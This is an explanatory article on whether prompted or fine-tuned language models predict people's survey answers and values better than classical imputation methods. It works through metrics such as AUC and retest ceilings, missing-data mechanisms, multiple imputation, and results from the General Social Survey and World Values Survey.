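# Do Language Models Predict a Person's Values Better than Classical Imputation Methods?

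## Predicting an answer a person has not given

Survey response prediction is the task of estimating how a particular person would answer a question, using that person's other answers, other people's answers, or both. Survey researchers have needed such estimates for decades because people skip questions, abandon long questionnaires, or are never asked a question because the organisers put it to only half the sample. Statisticians fill in missing answers by imputation, which replaces each missing value with an estimate based on the values that are present. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. They put a description of a person, known as a persona, into the model's prompt and ask how that person would reply. *Aplaud* (2026) defines the personalized survey response prediction problem as whether a language model can predict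 a person's answers to unseen questions from their answers to earlier ones.

Researchers can check a prediction only if they know the person's actual answer. They therefore take people's answers, hide some from the method, and compare its predictions with these held-out answers.

### A table with gaps

A survey is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each person and a column for each question.

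| | Age, sex, region | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | known | agree | disagree | agree | ? |
| Person 2 | known | agree | ? | disagree | ? |
| Person 3 | known | disagree | agree | disagree | ? |
| Person 4 | known | ? | ? | ? | ? |

*Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) distinguishes three prediction tasks, each for a different kind of gap. Person 2's gap under question 2 is a missing answer, because this person has answered other questions and other people have answered question 2. Person 4 is a new person, for whom the survey has some demographic facts but no answers. Question 4 is a new question, which nobody in the data has answered.

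A method can predict a missing answer from the person's other answers and from other people's answers to the same question. For a new person, it has only other people's answers and the person's demographics. A new question has no answers from anyone, and only its wording connects it to the rest of the data, so methods that don't process wording can't predict answers to it. Matrix factorization, for example, describes each person and each question by a few numbers computed from the known answers. Suh and colleagues point out that it can only fill in missing answers, because it can't compute those numbers for a person or question with no known answers.

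Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, add an intermediate case they call retrodiction, in which a survey asked a question in some years but not others and the model predicts the answers for the missing years. They also acknowledge that the survey contained other questions related to the ones they held out to test prediction on new questions, so good results on that test are weak evidence about topics the survey never covered, such as Korean pop music.

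Filling the gaps in a dataset differs from predicting single answers well. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) stress that imputation aims to restore the overall structure of the data and has its own criteria of success, which prediction scores do not reliably reflect.

### Attitudes and values

An attitude is a view of a particular thing, such as a carbon tax, a political party or the right of same-sex couples to marry. A value is a broad standard, such as equality, tradition or security, that a person applies across many such things. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the standard theories of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), written for the European Social Survey, holds that values apply across situations, serve as criteria for judging actions, policies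 and people, and are ranked by importance. People differ, for example, in whether they put achievement above justice. They rarely notice this ranking. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) adds that people become aware of their values mainly when a decision brings two of them into conflict.

Surveys mostly record attitudes. Of the 3,699 questions that Kim and Lee took from the US General Social Survey, 68% ask for attitudes or opinions, 27% ask about behaviour and the rest ask about facts. A researcher who wants to know people's values has to infer them from such answers, which Schwartz calls hazardous because several values can lie behind one attitude. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Circumstances also affect people's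 answers. Schwartz cites a study of a four-item scale that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people in each group.

Some surveys ask about values directly, and Schwartz proposed a set of items that do this. But on most survey data, a method that gets a held-out answer right has predicted an attitude. We can't tell from the score alone whether the method relied on anything resembling the person's values.

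### What each method has to work with

A prompted language model, meaning one used without further training, usually receives only one respondent's row of the table of answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) formalizes this setup for N respondents and M yes/no questions, where A<sub>ij</sub> equals 1 if respondent i said yes to question j. To predict respondent i's answer to a target question, the model receives the text of all the other questions with respondent i's answers, followed by the text of the target question, and returns a probability for each possible answer.

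A statistical method ignores the wording of the questions and learns from the other respondents how answers to the target question relate to answers to the rest. Suppose 999 of 1,000 respondents have answered a question on gun permits and one has not. The statistical method can use those 999 answers to calculate the question average, the mean human answer, almost exactly before it uses any information about the remaining person. The prompted model has to estimate that average from whatever its training text contained about gun permits.

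Researchers who run both kinds of method on the same data tend to note that the methods use different information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares prompted simulations of about 1,000 Americans with models trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, and treats the trained models as a benchmark for what the survey data can support. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) fits a regression to the same records that its language model received as personas. Because the regression also trained on other people's answers, the paper presents it "not as a competitor on the same information".

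Language models may also have information that classical methods lack, because their training text may include published poll results, commentary on them, and perhaps the survey data themselves. Suh and colleagues raise this worry about leakage, and developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to rule it out. Some language-model methods also use other people's answers, as classical methods do. Fine-tuning does this directly, by training the model further on survey answers. A prompt can do it indirectly. In one of their comparisons, Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each person's answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target, and identifying those ten requires other people's answers.

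A ranking alone is hard to interpret. If a statistical method beats a prompted language model by five points, it may draw better inferences about people, or it may just have had access to other respondents' answers to the question being predicted. The fair comparison depends on the use. Someone filling gaps in a finished survey already has those answers and has no reason to withhold them from any method. Someone drafting a new question doesn't have them yet, so can't use a method that needs them.

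### Accuracy and AUC

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of held-out answers that a method predicts exactly. It is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the questions were to guess. On the 150 core General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, random guessing scores 35%, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer scores 59.3%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore barely above the second baseline on those questions, but it would be well above the 20% that either baseline would be expected to score on questions with five equally popular options.

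Some studies use "accuracy" to mean closeness rather than exact matching. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) divides the gap between prediction and answer by the range of the scale, then subtracts the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6, the accuracy is 0.833, whereas exact matching would give 0. A method that predicted 4 for every question on that scale would score at least 0.5 on each one. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset behind several of the comparisons, uses exact matching for yes/no questions and closeness for numerical ones. Accuracy figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

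AUC (area under the curve) applies to agree/disagree questions where the method gives a probability for each reply. It is the chance that the method gave a randomly chosen "agree" answer a higher score than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kim and Lee prefer AUC to accuracy because it needs no arbitrary cut-off between a predicted yes and a predicted no, and because it still works when most people give the same answer to a question. The result depends heavily on whether the two answers in a pair come from the same question.

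If 90 of 100 people agree on question A and 10 agree on question B, a method that uses only the question averages predicts 0.9 for everyone on A and 0.1 for everyone on B. Rounding these predictions to yes or no gives the right answer for 90 people on each question, an accuracy of 90%. Pooling the answers to both questions for the AUC gives 100 "agree" and 100 "disagree" answers, which make 10,000 pairs with one of each.

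| "Agree" answer from | "Disagree" answer from | Number of pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 0.9) | B (score 0.1) | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | right order | 8,100 |
| A (score 0.9) | A (score 0.9) | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B (score 0.1) | B (score 0.1) | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B (score 0.1) | A (score 0.9) | 10 × 10 = 100 | wrong order | 0 |

The total credit is 9,000 out of 10,000, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. Within each question, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. The method does not distinguish between any of the 100 people, even though two of its scores look excellent.

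Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula, in work on whether early signals in a language model's reasoning predict that it will solve a problem. If λ is the fraction of pairs that come from the same question, then

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions).

In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUC between questions is 8,100/8,200, or about 0.988, and the sum again comes to 0.90. The problem is worse in longer surveys. When everyone answers all M questions, same-question pairs make up at most 1/M of the total, so with 100 questions at least 99% of the pooled score comes from comparisons between different questions, which depend largely on the questions' averages. The gap between pooled and within-question scores can be similarly wide in real data. Bulut reconstructed a published predictor of success that scored 0.849 when pooled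 but 0.496 within single problems.

A check by Kim and Lee shows the effect in survey data. Their model represents each respondent by a list of learned numbers. When they shuffled those lists, so that every prediction used the wrong person's list, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still far above guessing. When they shuffled the questions instead, it fell to 0.509. Question averages alone would probably have scored somewhat better than 0.720, because using the wrong person's list makes predictions worse.

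A method can also score an AUC above 0.5, even within a single question, by learning only which people tend to agree with most statements, without using what the question is about. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found a similar effect in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, which studied a table of AI agents by tasks. When they assigned every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715, because some agents succeed more often than others whatever the task.

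The usual remedy is to score each question separately and then average the scores. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* does this, scoring each question by the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people. Ahn and colleagues also subtract the question's average from every answer and every prediction. This leaves only each person's deviation from the average, so a prediction that is the same for everyone gets no credit.

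### The retest ceiling

People do not always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues asked the same participants the same questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched. This inconsistency limits how accurately a method can predict a person's answers, and that limit is called the retest ceiling. Many studies account for it by reporting normalized accuracy, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as the method's accuracy divided by the participant's own retest accuracy on the same items. A score of 1.0 means the method predicts the participant's answers as accurately as the participant reproduces them.

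The division used to normalize accuracy makes scores look higher but does not adjust for question averages. Predicting the most common answer for everyone is 59.3% accurate, which becomes a normalized accuracy of 0.75.

Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling either, because the first answer is as noisy as the second. Imagine someone who is undecided and says "agree" eight times out of ten. Two of this person's answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, yet a method that always predicts "agree" is right 80% of the time. For correlations there is an exact version, which *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies to people's ratings of how safe streets look:

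r(prediction, observed answer) = r(prediction, true view) × √reliability.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that is stable rather than noise. If reliability is 0.64, two rounds of answers correlate at 0.64, but a perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with the answers at √0.64 = 0.8. The square of that correlation is again 0.64. Ahn and colleagues' ceiling is in this squared form, as the stable share of the variance in deviations.

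### Where an accurate prediction can come from

A method may get a held-out answer right because of the question average. Nine people in ten agree, so it predicts agreement.

A method may also rely on correlated questions, meaning questions whose answers tend to go together across people. Surveys contain many of these because designers measure one thing with several similar items. If a person has said that homosexual couples should have the right to marry, a method can largely predict their answer to the next question about same-sex relationships without any information about why the two answers agree. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, note that similar wording is a known source of correlation between answers. They therefore test language models against simple baselines that derive the new answer from the person's reply to a similarly worded question.

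A prediction may also come from inferring the person's values. Answers on churchgoing, obedience in children and respect for the flag can suggest that someone ranks tradition highly, which in turn suggests their view of couples living together before marriage, even though no earlier question asked about it. People usually mean this kind of inference when they say that a model understands someone.

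It is hard to tell whether a method predicts answers from a person's values or only from correlations between questions, since a shared value is often why two questions correlate. A statistical method can use these correlations without representing any value. Researchers can partly separate the two by changing the information the method receives. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) includes a baseline that separates what the persona adds from the effect of majority answers. In other conditions, the model receives the person's earlier answers to questions that share words with the target question, or to questions that are similar in meaning but worded differently.

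## How statistical methods fill in a missing answer

Statistical methods for filling gaps treat a survey as a table of numbers. They would do the same calculations on a table of customers' film ratings. Recommender systems fill in tables of that kind to suggest films or products that people may like. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) treats skipped survey questions and unrated products as cases of the same problem.

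As an example, the table below shows six people's answers to three questions, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The sixth person has answered questions A and B but not C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 6 | 1 | 1 | ? |

### The question average

The simplest method fills the gap with the question average. Two of the five people who answered C said yes, so the average is 0.4. If the prediction must be yes or no, majority vote rounds 0.4 down to 0, meaning no. Anyone else who didn't answer C would get the same prediction.

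Researchers sometimes divide respondents into groups and fill in a person's missing answer with their group's average. *Imputing missing answers in the World Values Survey* (Golubovikj, 2022) uses each country's average as the simple baseline and notes that choosing the right groups is often difficult. In the six-person table, grouping people by their answer to A reverses the prediction. The other two people who said yes to A also said yes to C, so the sixth person's group average is 1.

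### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour prediction forms a separate group for each person, made up of the k closest people who answered the target question, and averages their answers. The simplest measure of distance is the number of questions two people answered differently. The sixth person is at distance 0 from persons 1 and 2, distance 1 from person 5, and distance 2 from persons 3 and 4. With k = 2, the average is 1. With k = 3, the group also includes person 5 and the average falls to 0.67, which still rounds to yes. With k = 5, the group includes everyone who answered, so the average is the question average, 0.4.

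Choosing k is a compromise, because a small k makes the prediction depend on the quirks of a few people and a large k pulls it towards the average answer to the question. Survey statisticians call the neighbours "donors" and this family of methods "hot-deck imputation".

The distance gives A and B equal weight, although A matches C for all five people and B differs from C for person 5. In a survey of 300 questions, if most are irrelevant to the target, their answers can affect the distance more than the few relevant ones do. Regression addresses this by estimating a weight for each question.

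### MICE and predictive mean matching

A linear regression of C on A and B finds the weights that give the smallest total squared error among the five people who answered C. The best weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, which fit all five answers exactly. With these weights, the regression predicts 1 for the sixth person.

On real data, a regression returns values such as 0.73 or even 1.2, which nobody can have given as an answer. Predictive mean matching gets round this by using the regression only to choose donors:

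1. Regress C on the other questions, and calculate a predicted value for everyone. In the example these are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the first five people and 1 for the sixth.
2. Find the people with known answers whose predicted values are closest to the sixth person's. With two donors, these are persons 1 and 2.
3. Pick one donor at random and copy that person's real answer to C, which is 1.

This method matches people on a single number that reflects how much each question matters, whereas nearest-neighbour prediction would match them on all their answers. The standard software package, mice, uses five donors by default, and Holtdirk and colleagues kept that setting after pools of 1, 3, 10 and 20 donors gave larger errors. But in the six-person table, five donors would be everyone else, so the sixth person would get a 1 only 40% of the time.

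Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) extends this to tables in which many questions have gaps. Because the predictors also have gaps, MICE first fills every gap with a placeholder, such as an answer drawn at random from the same column. It then regresses the first incomplete question on the others and replaces that question's placeholders with new imputations. It does the same for each remaining incomplete question, then repeats the whole cycle until the imputations stabilize. If only one question has gaps, one pass is enough.

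MICE can use any suitable kind of regression. Kim and Lee used logistic regression, which is designed for yes/no answers, and predicted each target from the 40 questions most correlated with it. Holtdirk and colleagues also tested a version that uses decision trees instead of regression.

### One model per question

Someone who only wants to predict single answers can skip the chaining and train a separate supervised model for each question, with the known answers to that question as the outcome and people's other answers as the predictors.

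Ridge regression is the simplest of these models. If c<sub>i</sub> is person i's answer, ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction and b<sub>j</sub> is the weight on question j, it minimizes

Σ(c<sub>i</sub> − ĉ<sub>i</sub>)² + λ Σ b<sub>j</sub>².

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty helps when there are hundreds of predictors and few respondents, because ordinary regression then fits patterns that arose by chance. In the example, with A as the only predictor, ordinary regression gives A a weight of 1. Setting λ to 1.2 halves this weight and lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.7. The stronger the penalty is relative to the evidence, the closer ridge regression's prediction gets to the question average, which is 0.4 here. Once λ exceeds 6, the prediction rounds to no.

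XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. A tree splits people into groups by their answers. If the settings allow groups as small as two, the first split in the example would be on A, because that separates the people who said yes to C from those who said no. Trees can also find combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, trust in government might predict support for a policy among one party's voters but not the other's.

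TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the complete rows of a new table and returns a probability for each possible answer in the incomplete rows, so researchers don't need to train a new model from scratch. Holtdirk and colleagues applied it to one question at a time and gave it people's characteristics and answers as numbers and categories, without the wording of the questions.

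### Matrix factorization

The methods so far predict one column from the others. Matrix factorization fits the whole table at once. It gives each person i a short list of numbers u<sub>i</sub> and each question q a list v<sub>q</sub> of the same length. To predict an answer, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, written u<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>q</sub>. The lists are chosen to minimize

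Σ (s<sub>iq</sub> − u<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>q</sub>)² + λ (Σ‖u<sub>i</sub>‖² + Σ‖v<sub>q</sub>‖²),

where s<sub>iq</sub> is person i's answer to question q, the first sum covers only the known answers, and ‖u<sub>i</sub>‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u<sub>i</sub>. As in ridge regression, the second term penalizes large values.

A common way to find the lists is alternating least squares. The algorithm starts with arbitrary lists for the questions. It holds those fixed and finds each person's list by ridge regression of that person's answers on the question lists. It then holds the people's lists fixed, updates the question lists in the same way, and repeats both steps. Kim and Lee ran 15 rounds on the General Social Survey, with lists of 50 numbers and a ridge penalty of λ = 10.

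In the six-person table, one number for each person and one for each question are enough. With no penalty, the best fit gives questions A, B and C the numbers 1.03, 1.16 and 1.00, and gives the sixth person 0.91. The predicted value for the sixth person's missing answer to C is therefore 0.91 × 1.00 = 0.91. Each person's number here measures how readily they say yes to these three questions. Persons 3 and 4 get 0, and person 5, who said yes only to B, gets 0.34.

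The method works only if a few such scales can account for most of the answers. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) relies on this assumption to shorten questionnaires. Its procedure picks the most informative questions for each respondent and fills in the other answers by matrix factorization. The paper's 2019 preprint states the assumption and says that survey questions satisfy it in practice.

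Squared error is awkward for answers that are not quantities, such as a choice between political parties. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) extends low-rank factorization to yes/no, ordered and categorical answers, so one factorization can cover a questionnaire with several types of question.

### What the correlations contribute

| Method | Predicted value for C | Rounded |
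|---|---|---|
| Question average | 0.40 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear regression on A and B | 1.00 | 1 |
| Predictive mean matching, two donors | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression on A, λ = 1.2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Matrix factorization, one number each | 0.91 | 1 |

Every method except the question average predicts yes, and they do so because the columns are correlated. For a regression on one question, the formula makes this explicit:

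predicted C = average of C + r × (s<sub>C</sub>/s<sub>A</sub>) × (answer to A − average of A),

where r is the correlation between A and C, and s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>C</sub> are their standard deviations. The sixth person's deviation on A is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The correlation is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, so the prediction is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Question B has a correlation of only 0.67 with C, and the sixth person's deviation on it is 0.4, so a regression on B alone predicts 0.67. If r were zero, the second term would vanish and everyone would get the question average.

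Shuffling column C gives the same result. Its two yes answers can be distributed among the five people in ten ways. Persons 1 and 2, the sixth person's nearest neighbours, both get a yes in one of these arrangements, exactly one of them does in six, and neither does in three. Their average answer across all ten arrangements is (1 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0)/10 = 0.4, the same as the average for all five people. Shuffling removes the link between the columns, so the neighbours are on average no more informative than the whole group.

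The calculation is the same whether A and C nearly repeat each other or are linked only by a shared value. Statistical methods are therefore a useful baseline for language models, because their scores show how accurate predictions based on correlations alone can be.

### Why the answer is missing

The calculations above assume that people who skipped a question resemble the people who answered it, at least after taking their other answers into account. Whether this is true depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

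- Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any answer or characteristic, as when a survey puts a question to a randomly chosen half of the sample.
- They are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the data record. The name is misleading, since the gaps can follow a strong pattern.
- They are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on something the data do not record, often the missing answer itself.

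Suppose a survey includes 100 liberals, of whom 80 agree with a statement, and 100 conservatives, of whom 20 agree. The true overall average is 50%. In each row of the next table, 50 of the 200 people skip the question. The last column shows the overall average after filling in each missing answer with the average for that person's group.

| Who skips the question | Mechanism | Agreement among those who answered | Agreement after filling the gaps |
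|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of each group | Completely at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half of the conservatives | At random | 60% | 50% |
| Half of those who would disagree | Not at random | 67% | 61% |

In the second row, the conservatives who answered are typical of those who did not, so knowing people's ideology removes the error. In the third row, knowing ideology removes only about a third of the error, because too few of the people who disagree remain among those who answered in either group. This shortage cannot be detected from the observed data.

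Researchers who hide answers at random are testing a method under the first mechanism, which is the easiest. The hidden answers also come from people who were willing to answer. People who refuse a question about income or abortion may differ from them in ways that such a test can't detect.

Some studies hide answers according to a pattern instead, but they define "not at random" differently. Kim and Lee made the gaps depend on demographic facts such as age, race and religion, which they withheld from the methods. Holtdirk and colleagues made the gaps depend on the hidden answer itself. Gaps of this second kind are probably harder to correct for, because a person's other answers can reveal a good deal about their age or religion.

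### Drawing answers and pooling the results

Suppose 100 people skipped a question, and a model correctly gives each of them a 70% chance of agreeing. Filling in "agree" for all of them gets the most individual answers right on average, about 70. But the completed data will then show unanimous agreement in a group where about 30 people disagree.

Imputation draws each answer at random instead, with a 70% chance of "agree". About 70 of the filled-in answers are then "agree", which matches the true share, although only 58% of all the filled-in answers match the person's true answer (0.7² + 0.3²). Random draws therefore improve the dataset even though they make individual answers less accurate. When Holtdirk and colleagues switched the same model, TabPFN, from the likeliest answer to random draws, the share of its 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value rose from 0.42 to 0.90.

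A single draw is still a guess, and an analysis that treats it as a real answer will be too confident. Multiple imputation therefore produces several completed datasets, often five, with different draws in the gaps. The researcher runs the same analysis on each and combines the results using rules that the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1987. The pooled estimate is the mean of the separate estimates, and its total variance is

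T = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

- m is the number of completed datasets.
- W is the within-imputation variance, the average of the squared standard errors from the m analyses. It reflects the ordinary uncertainty of working with a sample.
- B is the between-imputation variance. To calculate it, square the difference between each estimate and the mean, add up the squares and divide by m − 1. It reflects the uncertainty due to the gaps.
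- The extra B/m allows for the fact that m is a small number.

For example, estimated support for a policy might be 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% in five completed datasets, each with a standard error of 2 points. The pooled estimate is 50%. W is 0.02² = 0.0004 and B is 0.00025, so T = 0.0004 + 1.2 × 0.00025 = 0.0007. The pooled standard error is the square root of T, or about 2.6 points.

The confidence interval uses a t distribution to allow for the small number of imputations. The distribution has (m − 1)(1 + W/((1 + 1/m)B))² degrees of freedom, about 22 here, and the 95% interval runs from 44.5% to 55.5%. An analyst who used only one dataset, such as the one with 50%, would report a narrower interval of 46% to 54%.

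The pooled variance can include only the uncertainty reflected in the draws. In the six-person table, predictive mean matching with two donors fills the gap with 1 every time, so B is zero and the pooled variance is the same as if the sixth person's answer were known. Five people are far too few to justify that certainty. Proper multiple imputation, in Rubin's sense, also draws new regression weights for each dataset, because another sample would have produced different weights. Of the methods that Holtdirk and colleagues compared, only MICE with predictive mean matching does this.

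### New people and new questions

The question average works for a new person because it is the same for everybody. Nearest neighbours, MICE and the supervised models also work if the table has columns for age, region and other demographics, because they can use these as predictors in place of the missing answers.

Matrix factorization still needs a few answers from the new person. Without any, the only term left in its objective for that person is the penalty, and minimizing it sets all the person's numbers to zero. The model then predicts 0 for every question, or the question's average if averages were subtracted first. Once the person has answered a few questions, one more ridge regression places them on the existing scales.

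None of these methods can predict answers to a question nobody has answered yet, because they ignore the question's wording. Kim and Lee tested a form of matrix factorization that uses wording by fitting two tables together, one of answers and one describing each question's text. Both tables use the same list of numbers for each question, so questions with similar wording end up with similar lists. In principle, this method could predict answers to a new question, but Kim and Lee reported results only for questions with some known answers. Adding the text made predictions of missing answers very slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.853 or 0.854, compared with 0.856 without it.

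### Matrix factorization and MICE on sparse surveys

*Sparse Data Reconstruction, Missing Value and Multiple Imputation through Matrix Factorization* (Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on sparse surveys, in which most answers are missing. Kim and Lee report that matrix factorization did as well as or better than MICE and Amelia, another multiple imputation program.

Kim and Lee's data are an extreme case of missing answers. Their table has about 255 million cells for 68,846 people, but fewer than 6% of the cells contain an answer because each wave of the General Social Survey asks only some of the questions. They hid a tenth of the known answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. Matrix factorization had an AUC of 0.856 and an accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 0.780 and 75.1% for MICE.

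Sparse data are hard for MICE because most of its predictor values are also missing. If nobody answered both questions in a pair, MICE can estimate the relationship between them only from imputed values. Matrix factorization fits only the known answers. It can connect two questions that were never asked together through a third that was asked with each of them.

But part of the difference in AUC probably comes from how Kim and Lee scored MICE. They drew five yes/no imputations for each missing answer and averaged them, so the score could take only six values and contained random noise. Suppose the regression correctly gives one person a 70% chance of saying yes and another a 50% chance. Scores based on these probabilities would always rank the first person higher, but averages of five draws would do so only about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The noise affects accuracy less, because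 accuracy depends only on whether the average is above one half, and the two methods' accuracies are much closer than their AUCs.

The advantage of matrix factorization did not depend on hiding answers completely at random.

| How Kim and Lee hid the answers | Matrix factorization, AUC | MICE, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.856 | 0.781 |
| At random | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Not at random | 0.794 | 0.727 |

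Both methods did worse in the two tests where the gaps followed a pattern. In those tests, Kim and Lee removed the 10% of answers that a model rated most likely to be missing. This can eliminate nearly all the answers of a particular kind, leaving the methods few similar ones to learn from.

The advantage may disappear when fewer answers are missing. Golubovikj compared matrix factorization and a second recommender method with nearest neighbours and regression-based imputation on the World Values Survey, which has over 80,000 respondents and 290 questions. The recommender methods performed about as well as the established ones but no better. The World Values Survey asks every respondent most of its questions, so regressions have far more complete rows to learn from than in the General Social Survey. Kim and Lee consider either MICE or matrix factorization adequate for scattered gaps in a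 moderately complete table, which fits both results.

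## World Values Survey answers predicted from similar people

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work, politics and trust. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned its answers into IndieValueCatalog, a benchmark covering 253 questions and about 93,000 people. They object to describing people by demographic groups because this hides differences within a group and can turn into stereotyping. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a model can infer a person's views from their other statements.

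### From questionnaire to statements

Jiang and colleagues rewrote the possible answers to each question as first-person statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They made two versions. The polar version keeps only which side a person is on, while the refined version also keeps how strongly they hold the view. Suppose a person answers that religion is "rather important". A method that predicts "very important" is right on the polar version, because both answers are on the "important" side, but wrong on the refined version.

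For each of 800 test people, a method received up to 200 of the person's statements and had to pick the person's statement for each of 39 other questions. Those questions come from all 13 of the survey's categories. Some, such as ethical norms and religious values, fit the benchmark's name, but others cover happiness, perceptions of corruption and interest in politics, which are not values in Schwartz's sense.

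Holding out one question leaves the rest of its category in the prompt. For example, a method may have to predict someone's view of abortion when the prompt already contains their view of divorce. Both language models and statistical methods can therefore score well by using answers to closely correlated questions.

### Similar people beat GPT-4o

The similar-people baseline is a nearest-neighbour method that predicts a person's answers from those of the people who share the most statements with them. The fine-tuned models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

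| Method | Information about the test person | Survey answers from other people | Accuracy, polar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | none | 45.4% |
| Majority vote | none | yes | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 200 statements | none | 63.5% |
| Majority among similar people | 200 statements | yes | 73.7% |
| Best fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | up to 200 statements | yes | 74.7% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse than majority vote, which predicts the same answer for everyone in the world. GPT-4o may still have made useful inferences about individuals from the 200 statements, but lost the benefit by misjudging what people in general think, which majority vote takes straight from the data. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether this happened.

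Majority vote scores 19.6 points higher than random choice, which is most of the fine-tuned model's total gain. Predicting from similar people adds another 8.7 points, and the fine-tuned model adds 1.0 more. The similar-people method therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the fine-tuned model's gain over majority vote, even though it only counts matching answers and doesn't use the wording of the questions.

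Some of those 8.7 points may reflect differences between countries rather than between individuals. The majority vote pools respondents from all countries, and people who share many answers often share a country. If most Egyptians and few Japanese say that religion is important to them, a method that matches an Egyptian with other Egyptians will usually predict that answer correctly without detecting anything that distinguishes one Egyptian from another. A majority vote within each country would be a harder baseline to beat and would better measure how well a method distinguishes individuals.

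The fine-tuned model also had an advantage over GPT-4o because it was trained on other people's answers to all 253 questions, including the held-out ones. It was therefore tested on missing answers, not on new questions. The result shows that a language model can learn the correlations in a survey about as well as a nearest-neighbour method can. It doesn't show whether reading the questions helps when nobody has answered them yet, which is where a language model should be most useful.

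### Does the fine-tuned model need less data?

Averaged over the polar and refined versions, the fine-tuned model scored 67.7% and predictions from similar people in the whole pool scored 66.6%. The 1.1-point gap is small but probably not due to chance, since each version has 31,200 predictions (800 people times 39 questions). The way methods were selected could have widened or narrowed the gap. Jiang and colleagues chose the number of similar people, 24, by looking at results on the test people, which inflates the baseline's score. Reporting the best of several fine-tuned models also inflates the fine-tuned score.

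When the researchers restricted the pool of potential neighbours to 1,600 people, the baseline's accuracy fell to 62.4%. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning is more sample-efficient, meaning that it is more accurate with the same amount of data. That argument holds only if the fine-tuned model also learned from about 1,600 people.

The fine-tuned model probably learned from many more people than the 1,600 in the baseline's pool. According to the paper's appendix, the model was trained on 1,600 examples per question, or 404,800 examples across the 253 questions. Each example can include up to 200 of a person's other statements. The paper never gives the total number of different people. Its limitations section mentions 200 people per question, which fits 1,600 examples per question only if each person supplied about eight of them.

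The total depends on whether the same people were reused from one question to the next. If the training set drew people afresh for each question, at random from the roughly 92,000 who were not test people, the expected totals are easy to calculate:

| People per question | Same people for every question | New random draw for every question |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | about 39,000 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | about 91,000 |

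For the bottom right cell, the chance that a given person is left out of one draw is 1 − 1,600/92,000, or about 0.983. The chance of being left out of all 253 draws is 0.983²⁵³, or about 1%. Under that design, the fine-tuned model would have been trained on nearly everyone, so the fair comparison would be with the whole-pool baseline, which scored 66.6%.

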